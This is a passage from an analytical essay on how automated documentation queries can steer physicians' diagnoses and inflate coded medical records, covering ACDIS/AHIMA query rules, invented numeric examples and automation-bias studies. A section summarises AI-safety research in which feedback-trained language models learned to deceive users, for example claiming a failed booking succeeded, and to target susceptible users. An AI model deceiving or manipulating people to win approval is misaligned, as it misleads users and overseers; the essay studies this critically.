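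Even so, the first option in the compliant version is a diagnosis that the doctor had not written. ACDIS and AHIMA allow the options in any order, but they forbid software to use an order that steers the provider. An open-ended question would avoid the problem by asking what condition the oxygen was treating, with a blank for the answer. According to Bryant, the guidelines preferred that format in 2016. The 2026 brief still permits it but now prefers questions that list diagnoses, because free-text answers can be difficult to interpret. The 2022 edition gave a more specific reason, which was that the answer might not match the documentation coders need.

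### Asking again

The brief treats sending the same or a substantially similar query, to the same provider or another one, as noncompliant if the intent is to pressure, override or get around the provider's judgement. Without this restriction, the other rules would achieve little, because a hospital could repeat a query until it liked the answer. A follow-up is legitimate if new findings have arrived or the first answer lacks necessary detail, such as when a provider confirms heart failure but doesn't give its type.

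Suppose the pneumonia patient's doctor chooses "low oxygen without acute respiratory failure". A second query that evening would be reasonable if a new blood gas result suggested acute respiratory failure. It would be unreasonable to send the same findings to the supervising physician because the first answer didn't raise the payment.

ACDIS/AHIMA's simpler 2022 rule barred repeating a query "until a desired response is received". The 2026 version depends on intent and pattern, which is fairer to a CDI specialist with a good reason to ask twice. It is also harder to enforce, because a chart rarely shows why somebody sent a query. Intent is even harder to establish when software repeats the query. If a prompt reappears every time the doctor opens the note, even after the doctor has declined the diagnosis, an auditor would have to ask what the people who configured it intended.

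For automated queries, ACDIS and AHIMA add that staff may not follow up by hand solely to override the provider's answer when there are no new clinical indicators. Hospitals may follow up on unanswered queries under their own policies. If nobody answers a query after the hospital has escalated it, staff should close it and code from the existing chart.

The answer "unable to determine" means that the provider lacks the data to reach a conclusion, yet the brief allows hospitals to review such answers case by case and escalate some of them. Livanta (2023), the contractor that reviewed hospital claims adjusted to a higher Medicare payment, was stricter and advised against putting the same question to a different physician after this answer. Livanta's advice protects the provider's judgement better, because a doctor who reports that the evidence is insufficient has answered the question, and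 asking a colleague to judge the same evidence looks like a search for a more useful reply.

### Searching old records

A query may draw on an earlier visit only if the current chart contains a reason to look there. ACDIS and AHIMA use "mining" to mean systematically searching old records, without such a reason, for diagnoses to import. Codes describe the current encounter, and an old condition may have resolved or had no effect on it. Norwood's *Final/updated ACDIS/AHIMA physician query practice brief is out* (2022) warns in particular against querying past acute conditions that would add HCC weight but are no longer relevant.

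In its 2016 ethical standards, as Bryant quotes them, AHIMA told coders not to use information from other encounters to generate a query. By 2019, AHIMA and ACDIS allowed it when the information was clinically pertinent. They pointed out that electronic records had made a patient's history easy to access, and that Medicare and many insurers now combined data from several settings.

The pneumonia patient's low saturation is a sufficient trigger. A CDI specialist could check last year's clinic notes for the patient's usual saturation and might find that it is 88%, which would be evidence against respiratory failure. Searching the same notes for anything that might raise the payment would be mining.

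The trigger is easy to find, however, because it can be any symptom, medicine or finding that "a reasonable query professional would recognize as potentially related" to an earlier condition, even if it doesn't establish a diagnosis. A human reviewer normally notices something in the current chart and then looks back. Software can read the whole history first and then search the current chart for something that matches each old diagnosis. If the patient takes a dozen medicines, it will find many matches.

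This is still mining on a literal reading, because ACDIS and AHIMA require a current indicator that "prompted the review", and here the old diagnosis did. The query would look the same whichever prompted the review, so an auditor would need to know how the software searches.

### When the query names only one diagnosis

Some queries that the brief permits look leading. In one sample query, a patient with chronic lung disease uses home oxygen, and their saturation has stayed at its usual level. The query offers only two answers: "Chronic respiratory failure" and "Other explanation of clinical findings (please specify)". The 2022 ACDIS/AHIMA edition used a similar case but also offered a milder label, "Chronic respiratory insufficiency". The 2026 version drops that option and describes the patient's oxygen levels in more detail.

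ACDIS and AHIMA reason that an option is not leading if the indicators cited in the query support it, because it then introduces no new information. They also exclude unsupported options, which can leave only one diagnosis, as the 2022 edition acknowledged would occasionally happen. Adding an implausible second diagnosis would lengthen the list without giving the provider any more choice.

That reasoning shows that the evidence came from the chart, but the query's format could still steer the provider. The example asks nearly the same thing as the yes/no question "Does the patient have chronic respiratory failure?", which the brief forbids if the diagnosis is new. If anything, the permitted version is harder to decline, because "no" takes one click, while "other" requires the provider to think of another explanation and type it. A provider who considers the existing diagnosis of lung disease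 sufficient has no ready-made answer to select.

A query that names only one diagnosis is at least mildly leading, if steering by format counts as leading. The steering does little harm when the findings have only one plausible explanation, which is the situation ACDIS and AHIMA have in mind. But the query writer has to decide that no other explanation is plausible, which is close to the diagnostic judgement that coders and CDI staff are not authorised to make. When software writes the query, its designers may have made that decision in advance for thousands of patients.

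ACDIS and AHIMA limit this permission by forbidding queries that selectively leave out answer choices in a way that could influence the provider. The commercial tool that MedLearn's columnist saw, which offered only acute systolic heart failure, would break that rule. A hospital could make declining as easy as agreeing by including an option such as "no further clarification is needed", which the 2022 edition suggested for tracking queries that providers consider unnecessary. The format can also work against a diagnosis. Another example in the brief is a query about an old kidney injury on a problem list, and its only listed options are "resolved" and "other".

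The permission to introduce a new diagnosis among the answers rests on the same argument about supporting evidence. It fits oddly with the other rules, which keep an undocumented diagnosis out of the title and the indicators. The best defence is that the provider reaches the answers after the evidence and sees them next to an open alternative. There is also a practical reason, which is that many queries exist because a diagnosis is missing, and a doctor who gets only a blank space may write another phrase that can't be coded.

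The drawback is that the query supplies the diagnostic terms. The pneumonia patient's doctor may have thought only that the patient had low oxygen saturation and needed supplemental oxygen. If the query offers "acute hypoxic respiratory failure", the doctor may accept it as the coder's name for the same thing, although it describes a more serious illness.

"Unable to determine" is required only when a yes/no query asks whether a condition was present on admission. For multiple-choice templates, ACDIS and AHIMA recommend it "when appropriate based on the clinical scenario". They presumably consider the free-text option sufficient, since a provider can use it to say that the evidence is insufficient.

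Leaving "unable to determine" out of a query's answer options can still affect the coding. A doctor who is unsure and sees no such option may type "possible respiratory failure" in the space for other answers. If that wording is still in an inpatient's documentation at discharge, it produces a code, which "unable to determine" would not. Since including the option takes almost no effort, hospitals have little reason to omit it from a query about a doubtful diagnosis.

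How strongly any of these formats steers doctors has to be measured, and the brief's reference list contains no study comparing how providers answer differently worded queries. It contains coding rules, ethical standards and other professional papers.

### What changed between editions

Several of these rules changed between 2022 and the final text.

| Subject | ACDIS/AHIMA, 2022 | ACDIS/AHIMA, April 2026 draft | ACDIS and AHIMA, August 2026 |
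|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses offered | All that the evidence supports | Only those the evidence supports, with no minimum number | At least one that the evidence supports |
| "Unable to determine" | Required in yes/no queries | Required in yes/no queries | Required only in yes/no queries about presence on admission |
| Offering an uncertain diagnosis, such as "probable" | Rarely, unless the provider has used such a term | Allowed for inpatients if the evidence supports it | Allowed for inpatients if the evidence supports it, but "sparingly" |
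| Manual query after an automated one | Barred without new indicators | Barred without new indicators if its sole purpose is to override the answer | The same, and explicitly covers asking a different provider |

The change on uncertain diagnoses may affect payment the most because of how coders treat "probable" at discharge. The comment period seems to have produced a compromise between the 2022 rule and the more permissive draft. The final text gives examples of diagnoses that are hard to confirm, such as the type of pneumonia when there is no sputum culture.

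On manual follow-ups, the final brief covers asking somebody else, which the draft did not mention. But it kept the draft's reference to purpose, whereas in 2022 an auditor needed to establish only that a second query had gone out with no new evidence.

### Duties for hospitals that use software

Automated queries have to meet the same standard as human-written ones. This principle predates the current tools, since the 2016 edition, as Bryant quotes it, applied "regardless of credential, role, title, or use of any technological tools". The 2022 edition gave technology a few paragraphs and made the individual query professional responsible for telling good prompts from bad ones. ACDIS and AHIMA now devote a whole section to technology and hold the organisation's process owners accountable for every query that reaches a provider. They also count a vendor or technology platform that generates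 queries for a hospital as a "query professional", a term that covered only people in 2022.

The hospital's duties start before it switches the tool on. It should not assume that a vendor's product, or one built into its record system, writes compliant queries by default. CDI and compliance leaders must take part in evaluating, configuring and monitoring the tool. Staff who use it need training in its limitations and must remain able to recognise when it has generated a query for a bad reason. When ACDIS announced a white paper on documentation ethics in 2026, it warned that as responsibility for clarifying records spreads beyond CDI teams, people with no training in the query rules may break them inadvertently.

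Hospitals can review automated queries before delivery or audit them afterwards. Reviewing first prevents a leading query from reaching the provider, but it removes much of the speed that makes real-time prompts attractive. For queries that nobody reviews first, ACDIS and AHIMA call for structured audits "on a regular basis". They do not specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate, and they leave the frequency and method to each hospital's policies. A hospital whose software sends thousands of queries a year could therefore read 20 of them and claim to audit regularly.

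An audit also comes too late for providers who have already answered. The brief tells hospitals to correct noncompliant automated queries through the same process as other queries, and to have a policy for those already answered. It doesn't require them to recheck the resulting diagnoses.

ACDIS and AHIMA warn that a tool's configuration, training data or design may introduce "directional bias". For instance, if a hospital's CDI staff mostly sent queries asking for additional diagnoses and rarely questioned existing ones, a language model trained on those queries could reproduce the imbalance even if every query it wrote was neutral.

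The final brief also makes a concession that was not in the April draft. An automated query may provide its clinical indicators through a link or drop-down menu instead of displaying them, which keeps prompts short. But the pneumonia patient's doctor might then see only the question and the words "acute hypoxic respiratory failure", and would have to click to see the normal breathing rate. The query would comply even if the doctor never opened the link.

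### Standing, and the dispute with insurers

ACDIS and AHIMA write that their brief is neither an authoritative policy nor legally binding, and that it doesn't limit regulators or Medicare's audit contractors, who set their own criteria. They nevertheless call it the professional standard and suggest using it as a reference in legal matters.

The brief's test for outside reviewers is "substantial compliance". A query passes if it does not lead, includes relevant indicators with their sources, leaves out payment and quality scores, and lets the provider exercise independent judgement. The leading query about the pneumonia patient fails on all four points. A small lapse, such as a missing date on one indicator, does not make a query noncompliant, so the compliant query would still pass without one of its dates.

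ACDIS and AHIMA also state that the brief is not a basis for denying claims, and that using it as the sole reason for a denial, payment recovery or adverse audit finding is inconsistent with its purpose. This reverses the 2022 edition, which said that payers and auditors were to use the guidance in their reviews, including claim denials.

In October 2023, AHIMA and ACDIS issued an addendum to the 2022 edition of their practice brief. The addendum, which appears in ACDIS's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Industry Practice Brief* (2022), reported that insurers were challenging diagnoses by questioning whether the queries behind them were compliant. It advised hospitals to base their query policies on the brief and get insurers to agree to those policies in their contracts.

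The argument for the protection is that a flaw in a query is weak evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. Brundage Group's *2026 Practice Brief Draft*, a consultancy's commentary, describes insurers treating a diagnosis from a noncompliant query as "the fruit of the poisonous tree", the legal term for evidence a court excludes because of how the police obtained it. If the pneumonia patient was gasping for breath and needed high-flow oxygen, bold type in a query doesn't make the respiratory failure any less real, and a denial would leave the hospital unpaid for treating it. Hospitals might also hesitate to adopt demanding standards if every lapse could cost them a claim.

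A careful query doesn't guarantee payment either. Murphy points out in *ACDIS and AHIMA add Important new Addendum to Physician Query Brief* that insurers deny diagnoses even after a physician has reconfirmed them in response to a query about weak evidence. The coding guidelines require the hospital to report such a diagnosis, but many advisers recommend leaving it off the claim because reporting it can lead to wider audits or even a false claims case.

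One argument against barring outsiders from enforcing the query standard is that ACDIS and AHIMA, which wrote that restriction, represent the people who write queries. They also promoted their guidance as the standard for everyone. AHIMA's *Practice Brief Provides Updates for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2022) called it a "gold standard resource". Livanta, a Medicare reviewer, presented the brief's rules to hospitals as "industry standard guidelines", though with a disclaimer that its newsletter did not necessarily reflect CMS policy. According to Norwood's *What does the RADV Medical Record Reviewer Guidance say about physician queries?*, in its January 2020 guidance CMS told the auditors who check Medicare Advantage diagnoses to judge queries by AHIMA's guidelines. If outsiders may not enforce the standard, compliance depends on hospitals policing queries that can increase their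 own income.

The brief also has an internal difficulty. ACDIS and AHIMA's own rule lets a coder rely solely on the answer to a query if the query was compliant, so an insurer could fairly reply that the answer to a seriously noncompliant query does not qualify. CMS set a similar condition in 2001, when it allowed reviewers to consider query forms only if the forms were not leading.

The protection is most convincing for minor faults and for diagnoses that the rest of the chart clearly supports. An insurer that doubts such a diagnosis can argue from the clinical evidence. The protection is much less convincing for a borderline case, such as the pneumonia patient with a saturation of 88% and a normal breathing rate. The findings don't settle that diagnosis, so the claim depends on the doctor's judgement, and a leading query is a good reason to doubt that the judgement was independent. In any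 case, insurers have no duty to follow the brief's limits on its use unless they have accepted them in a contract.

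## What indirect write access means

Even if every query is compliant, the record can depend heavily on which queries the software sends.

A tool has direct write access to a record if it can create, change or delete entries itself. It has indirect write access if it can change the record predictably by influencing a person who has permission to edit it. The tool is only advising that person if the record stays much as it would have been without it, or changes in ways that nobody could predict from the tool's design.

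In the running example, a program that filed "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" in the pneumonia patient's chart under its own account would have direct write access. A program that asks the doctor what the oxygen was treating, and so makes the doctor more likely to write those words, has indirect write access. A link on every chart to the hospital's criteria for respiratory failure is probably just advice, unless it shifts what doctors write in a consistent direction. AutoDx comes close to direct access because it automatically inserts obesity into the draft note, but the text enters the record only when the doctor signs.

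### Permission and authority

Computer security researchers have long made a similar distinction between permission and authority. *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, defines permission as what a program may do to the things it can reach directly. Authority also includes the effects a program can cause through others. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read it. In a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) gave an example closer to medical records. If you have permission to call a service, and the service updates a database at your request, you have the authority to make that update.

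A documentation tool with read-only permission can still have authority to write to the medical record, because its queries can lead a provider to change it. An access review that lists the tool as read-only describes its permissions accurately but omits this authority.

A program can't affect a file if no chain of permitted interactions links them. If a chain exists, permissions alone can't determine whether the program can affect the file, because that also depends on how everyone along the chain behaves. Software that puts queries on a provider's screen has such a chain to the record. Miller and Shapiro criticise earlier security analyses for assuming that every intermediary is hostile, when some exist to limit what passes through them. A provider who checked each query against the patient and accepted only correct diagnoses would be that kind of intermediary, and the tool could then repair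 omissions in the record but not add errors.

The analogy is limited because Alice is a program and its code determines what it does, whereas a hospital can only estimate how its doctors will respond.

### Silencing the tool

A counterfactual test can separate indirect write access from advice: how much would the record differ if the tool were silent?

Nobody can observe the same chart both with and without the query. If the pneumonia patient's doctor was already about to write "acute respiratory failure" when the query appeared, the query changed nothing, even though the system counts it as accepted. Acceptance rates can therefore overstate a tool's influence, but a hospital can estimate the average difference queries make across many patients.

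Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give a formula for this kind of comparison. They wanted to measure how far a digital platform, such as a video site, can change what its users do. For each participant u, z(u) is that person's data as things stand, and z_f(u) is the data if the firm took action f. For N participants, the firm's performative power is

P = sup_f (1/N) × Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

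Here "dist" measures how much the two versions differ, E averages over chance, and "sup" selects the action with the greatest effect. For medical records, each u is a hospital stay, and z(u) is its coded diagnoses when the tool sends no queries. The action f is a selection policy, the rule for which charts and diagnoses the tool queries. If "dist" counts the codes that differ, P is the average number of codes per stay that the most influential policy would change.

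P refers to the most influential policy, so the effect of any one policy gives a lower bound on P. A hospital could find such a bound by measuring the effect of its current settings, without knowing how the software works or what its makers designed it to maximise. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey, adds that the measure can be used to judge what a platform could do in future as well as what it has already done. A hospital could therefore use the measure to assess a tool before buying it.

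The measure counts one change whether a false diagnosis is added or removed, so a hospital also needs the net change in the number of codes.

The hospital must also decide whether "silent" means that only AutoDx stops sending queries or that CDI staff stop too. Staff sent fewer queries after AutoDx arrived, so they might ask some of the same questions again if it were switched off. Comparing against staff who still send queries measures what AutoDx adds to their work, while comparing against no queries at all measures the influence of querying as a whole. Both comparisons could miss a slower effect, because a doctor who has answered 20 queries about low oxygen may write "acute respiratory failure" unprompted for the next patient.

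### The argument in three premises

The case for saying that query tools have indirect write access is short:

1. The tool's selection policy determines which questions reach providers.
2. Providers' answers are predictable in aggregate.
3. Answers become codes.

It follows that the selection policy predictably changes the coded record.

Hospitals have wide discretion over which discrepancies to query. AHIMA and ACDIS say that not every discrepancy needs a query, and they accept "lack of business need" as a reason not to send one. Hospitals increasingly use software to make these choices. According to HealthLeaders, Iodine Software supplies AdventHealth's chart-ranking tool. Iodine's *Maximize Reimbursement and Empower Your CDI Team* describes products that prioritise cases by "real-time data and financial impact".

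With a ranked list, a person still decides whether to send each query, so the software controls only part of the selection. AutoDx automatically sends its message for any chart that matches a rule. *Implementation of a Real-Time Documentation Assistance Tool* reports that 93.5% of admissions to the neurological intensive care unit after the launch had at least one note written with the tool.

The second premise requires only that doctors accept similar queries at a fairly stable rate. The rate can be low, and no one has to know how a particular doctor will answer. If doctors accepted 600 of last year's 1,000 queries about respiratory failure, they will probably accept about 600 of the next 1,000 similar ones. This is the premise most likely to fail when a hospital changes its policy sharply, because doctors who suddenly receive three times as many queries may start dismissing them, or accepting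 them without reading them.

The third premise holds for most but not all accepted queries, because the condition must still meet the reporting rules. AHIMA and ACDIS also warn that a coder may need further clarification if later information conflicts with the answer.

Together the premises give a simple estimate:

Expected added codes = cases queried × share accepted × share coded

If the tool sends 1,000 queries, doctors accept 60% of them, and 95% of those accepted are coded, the hospital can expect 570 added codes. If the hospital doubles the number of queries and the acceptance and coding rates stay the same, it gets 1,140 codes, even though doctors haven't changed how they answer queries. To find the tool's effect, the hospital would have to subtract the diagnoses that doctors would have written anyway.

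Indirect write access is limited because the tool can't place a chosen diagnosis in a chosen chart. However, it can influence the totals and patterns that payment systems and quality statistics use.

### An invented example of one-sided querying

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital has 10,000 stays, and in 1,000 of them the patient has a certain condition. The charts record the condition in 700 of these stays and miss it in 300. They also record it in 100 stays where the patient doesn't have it, so the charts show 800 stays with the condition.

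The hospital introduces a tool that searches only for missing diagnoses. It sends 250 queries about patients who have the undocumented condition and 200 about patients whose findings only resemble it. Doctors accept 90% of the first group of queries and 30% of the second, and coders code every accepted diagnosis. The tool therefore adds 225 true entries and 60 false ones.

A second version of the tool also sends doctors queries about existing entries that seem to lack support. Doctors withdraw 60 of the original 100 false entries, and we assume for simplicity that they withdraw no true ones.

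| | Before the tool | Tool seeks only missing diagnoses | Tool also questions existing diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True entries | 700 | 925 | 925 |
| False entries | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| Total recorded | 800 | 1,085 | 1,025 |
| Patients with the condition whose charts record it (sensitivity) | 70% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Entries that are true | 87.5% | 85.3% | 90.2% |

The one-sided tool greatly improves sensitivity, but the total goes from 200 too low to 85 too high. Before the tool, the 100 false entries offset a third of the 300 omissions. The tool corrected most of the omissions but none of the false entries, so the false entries now outnumber the remaining omissions.

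The overshoot comes mainly from questions that nobody asked, not from careless doctors, so neutral wording can't prevent it. If doctors had rejected all 200 mistaken queries, the total would still have reached 1,025. A one-sided tool that found all 300 missing cases and added no errors would have brought it to 1,100.

A large influence on the record does not by itself indicate inflation. The two-sided tool changes 345 codes and the one-sided tool changes 285, so the two-sided tool has more power over the record by Hardt and colleagues' measure. But its net increase is smaller, at 225 codes compared with 285.

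The two-sided tool is less attractive financially. If each entry were worth the roughly $5,000 that respiratory failure can add to a pneumonia stay, the 60 withdrawals would cost the hospital $300,000, the same amount the 60 false additions would bring in. A hospital with a one-sided tool still needs its CDI staff to question unsupported diagnoses.

### Tuning on acceptance or revenue

So far the tool has followed fixed rules. The effect can grow if its makers adjust it to raise the share of queries that doctors accept, or the revenue that follows.

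A doctor's acceptance of a query is some evidence that the query is correct. In the example, doctors accepted 90% of the correct queries and 30% of the mistaken ones, so a tool tuned on acceptance would learn to favour patients who have the condition. But it could also raise its acceptance rate by finding questions that doctors say yes to whether or not the patient has the condition.

Suppose the vendor tries new wording on the same 450 patients. Doctors now accept 96% of the correct queries and 50% of the mistaken ones, which makes 240 true additions and 100 false ones. Overall acceptance rises from 63% to 76%, so the vendor keeps the new wording, although 40 of the 55 extra entries are false. The vendor would make the same decision if it measured revenue instead. It would also have a reason to drop queries about doubtful existing diagnoses, because each successful one reduces revenue.

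This process can inflate the record even if the model has no goal of doing so, because the vendor needs only to compare two versions and keep the one with the higher score.

Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning from steering. A firm that learns improves its predictions on the data it already has, such as which patients probably have an undocumented condition. A firm that steers also considers how its own actions will change the data, for instance by running trials of competing versions. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering gains a firm little if its performative power is low. By the same logic, if doctors' answers depended only on the patient's condition, the vendor would gain nothing by rewording its messages. In their theoretical model, personalisation increases a firm's power, while competition and outside options reduce it. Doctors have few outside options if they can't sign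 a note until they have answered every message.

Vendors' marketing does not make clear whether they tune their products this way. Iodine Software says its AI "continuously learns from real-time data". CorroHealth, a competitor, says its product evolves with feedback from the CDI team, and it advertises "enhanced provider response with optimized queries". Neither company specifies what counts as success during training, so a hospital would need to ask before signing a contract.

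### Research on systems that influence their users

AI-safety researchers have studied the same problem in other products, mostly recommendation systems and chatbots. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) works out when a system can have an incentive to influence its users. It uses diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through that thing, to the system's reward. In the paper's example, a program recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts affect users' opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the program may gain by changing opinions, perhaps with posts that stir strong emotions.

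In the diagram for a query tool scored on acceptance, a path runs from the query through the doctor's judgement to the score. This shows that an incentive to influence the doctor's judgement is possible, but not how strong it is. For a system that recommends posts, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which the posts can't alter. A hospital could similarly score its query tool on whether reviewers who had never seen the query found the diagnosis in the evidence.

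An incentive can also have little effect until somebody starts selecting among versions of a program. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a program that repeatedly predicts two numbers, each of which averages zero. The best guess for both is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in later rounds. Ordinary learning programs almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained groups of programs in parallel, regularly replacing the worst 20% with copies of the best. Many groups, especially large ones, learned to guess above 0.5, although the measure of success had not changed.

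A vendor that compares versions across hospitals and keeps the most successful selects in much the same way, even if no single version learns anything. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, where this kind of selection made the predictions more accurate and shifted readers' interests faster and further. They built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation, so it doesn't show how often selection has this effect in practice, only that it can.

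Query tools can also change the data they later rely on. An accepted diagnosis becomes part of the chart and may then support a query at the next visit or help train the next model. If doctors often accept "acute respiratory failure" for patients with a saturation of 88% and a normal breathing rate, a model trained on their charts will learn that those findings indicate respiratory failure. Its queries will then look better supported than the original queries did.

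*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes a small language model trained on approval ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed ticket booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated the answer well. In another, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful action the user was considering. A query that omits the pneumonia patient's normal breathing rate works in a similar way.

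When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. A query tool that can identify individual doctors might likewise direct its doubtful questions to those who usually agree. An audit that sampled queries across the whole staff could easily miss this. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, which helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others.

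These users were simulations that the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences, points out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. Doctors who have examined the patient are well placed to do that. A query tool would therefore gain little by inventing findings and more by focusing on borderline cases, where the doctor's own knowledge doesn't settle the answer.

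Evidence from real users shows a similar but milder effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. The models favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users tended to rate only the final answer. Approval rates also differed between tasks, so a model could predict approval from the type of task without judging the quality of the response. A model trained to predict acceptance of documentation queries could take the same shortcut by learning which diagnoses or departments usually produce a yes. The chatbot's developers used these signals only as additional scores for ranking responses and chose not to optimise the chatbot on them directly.

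Language models that write queries may also apply pressure nobody requested. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses about public policy when the researchers explicitly steered the model towards them, and in 8.8% when they did not. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues. How often such cues would appear in a short clinical question is unknown.

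A documentation query system with no incentive to influence a doctor's diagnostic judgement could still influence it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training a system to disregard any reward it obtains through a "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is easy to manipulate and for which the right goal is hard to specify. A doctor's diagnostic judgement fits that description. But they caution that the system may still affect the delicate part as a side effect, so the method is safe only if these side effects are unlikely to do harm.

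*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) holds that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. One-sided querying doesn't meet that condition. The tool in the invented example followed fixed rules and gained nothing from any answer, so on this account it intended nothing, but the total was still too high. So a hospital that stopped rewarding acceptance would still have to change which questions the tool asks.

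### Three objections

A tool can have indirect write access even though doctors are free to refuse its queries and are legally accountable for the diagnosis. Refusals lower the share of queries accepted, but they cancel the tool's effect only if doctors refuse nearly everything. In the invented example, doctors refused 70% of the mistaken queries, a respectable rate, and the total was still too high. The freedom to refuse also did nothing about the 100 false entries already in the charts, because the one-sided tool never prompted anyone to review them. That freedom does matter if doctors use it accurately, and whether they do is an empirical question.

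Whether the one-sided tool improves the record depends on who uses the record and for what purpose. Most of the additions may be correct. In the example, 225 of 285 (79%) were, and the number of charts with an error about this condition fell from 400 to 235. That is an improvement for the next doctor who opens one of those charts, and even the total is closer to the truth than before. But insurers and ranking organisations compare totals over time and between hospitals. They would see a 36% rise in a condition that had not become more common, and a hospital without the tool would appear to treat healthier patients.

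The third objection is that human CDI staff have always chosen which questions to ask. They have, and by the definition used here they have indirect write access too. AutoDx's designers even adopted part of the staff's selection policy when they chose the first diagnoses based on which ones CDI staff queried most often.

With software, hospitals can review and query far more cases. 3M's *CDI Prioritization*, a sales infographic, puts a specialist's workload at 20 to 25 cases a day, so one person would need 400 to 500 working days to review 10,000 stays. AKASA, another vendor, says its software reviews every inpatient encounter. Iodine Software (2025) reports that one client's query volume rose 177% after the client adopted AI to prioritise cases. Vendors have an interest in making manual review look slow and their products look productive, but the difference in capacity is real.

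Software also makes the influence more uniform. Specialists differ in what they notice, so some of their mistakes cancel out, and any of them may question an entry that no rule covers. A tool repeats the same mistake in every chart that fits its rule, and one change to its settings can affect several hospitals overnight. But a hospital can switch the tool off for randomly chosen patients and measure the effect, which would be much harder with a specialist's habits.

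## Whether a clinician's agreement is an independent check

The clinician's final decision, usually cited in defence of query software, protects the record only if clinicians reliably reject wrong suggestions. That depends on what they know when they answer and how hard it is to say no.

### What an independent check requires

A check on a diagnosis is independent if the person checking it can find an error and is free to report it. To check a query independently, a provider needs to know the patient, have time to look into the question, be able to refuse without a penalty, and see evidence beyond what the sender selected.

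The best reason to ask providers is that they often know the patient. This reason is weaker if the query arrives a week later or goes to a colleague who has taken over the ward, and it hardly applies if the query concerns a condition the provider never dealt with.

Doctors may lack the time to check a query properly. To check one about respiratory failure, a doctor has to open the chart, find the cited readings and look for others that count against the diagnosis, whereas accepting it may take one click. According to ACP Hospitalist's *Do documentation improvement queries help?* (2022), some queries contain so much clinical information that it is hard to tell what needs clarifying, and others ask for facts that CDI staff could find in the chart themselves. Both kinds take up attention that doubtful queries need.

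Query-rate targets add to the number of queries. ACP Hospitalist criticises CDI programmes that judge their specialists by an arbitrary query rate, such as 35%, and adds that AI has made the problem worse. In ACDIS's *2025 CDI Week Industry Overview Survey*, 53% of respondents said their department aimed for a query rate between 21% and 40%.

Providers are formally free to refuse, since the query rules forbid hospitals to override a provider's judgement by asking again. But a provider who doesn't answer can expect someone to follow up. Another ACDIS report, which a vendor sponsored, mentions escalation policies that involve a hospital's top executives. The hospital system MedStar Health built a dashboard to track providers' responses to queries because some queries were closing before anyone had clarified the record. Unanswered queries do leave gaps, and tracking responses isn't a penalty,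 but it becomes a problem if the hospital also counts a "no" as a poor response.

The evidence is the hardest part of the check to keep independent, because whoever writes the query selects the findings. If software has chosen the patient, the diagnosis and the supporting findings, a provider who reads only the query is checking whether the diagnosis follows from those findings. The provider can always look in the chart for evidence the query left out.

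### What agreement rates show

The ACDIS survey had 783 respondents, most of whom work in CDI. Nearly 63% said providers answered 91–100% of their queries. In the 2026 survey the figure was a little over 57%, according to ACDIS's webinar announcement *A Knightly Quest* (2026). Agreement was also high in 2025, with almost 42% of respondents putting it at 91–100% and another 25% at 81–90%. These are estimates by individuals, not counts from hospitals, and a large hospital system could appear several times. The published totals also don't separate software-generated queries from staff-written ones.

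An agreement rate is an odd measure because a compliant query usually offers several answers, and its sender isn't supposed to prefer any of them. Somebody still has to decide which answers count as agreement. Departments also set goals for the rate, with 39% of respondents reporting a goal of 91–100% and 31% reporting one of 81–90%.

Agreement was higher where hospitals had an escalation policy. Among respondents with such a policy, 44% reported agreement of 91–100%, compared with 22% of those without one. The gap in response rates was smaller, at 65% and 51%. If escalation only made busy doctors answer their messages, it would probably affect responses more than agreement, so some doctors may be agreeing to avoid a follow-up. This evidence is weak because only about 11% of respondents, at most 85 people, had no policy, and hospitals with a policy may also have better-trained staff who write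 better queries.

A high agreement rate fits two very different situations, as these invented figures for two hospitals show. Each hospital sends 1,000 queries.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that suggest a correct diagnosis | 950 | 600 |
| Of these, accepted | 912 | 564 |
| Queries that suggest a wrong diagnosis | 50 | 400 |
| Of these, accepted | 8 | 356 |
| Agreement rate | 92% | 92% |

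Hospital A sends mostly good queries, and its doctors catch most of the bad ones. At Hospital B, two in five queries are wrong and the doctors accept nearly everything. The two hospitals have identical agreement rates, but Hospital B adds 356 false diagnoses to its records and Hospital A adds eight. Their refusals also differ little. Doctors refused 80 queries at each hospital, and were right to do so 42 times at Hospital A and 44 times at Hospital B.

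Doctors accept 16% of incorrect queries at Hospital A and 89% at Hospital B. A hospital cannot calculate this rate from its query system alone, because someone must first determine which queries were incorrect.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Researchers can establish whether a clinician's agreement is independent by giving clinicians advice in a laboratory that the researchers know is false. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw a suggested grade next to each image, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other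 40 were wrong.

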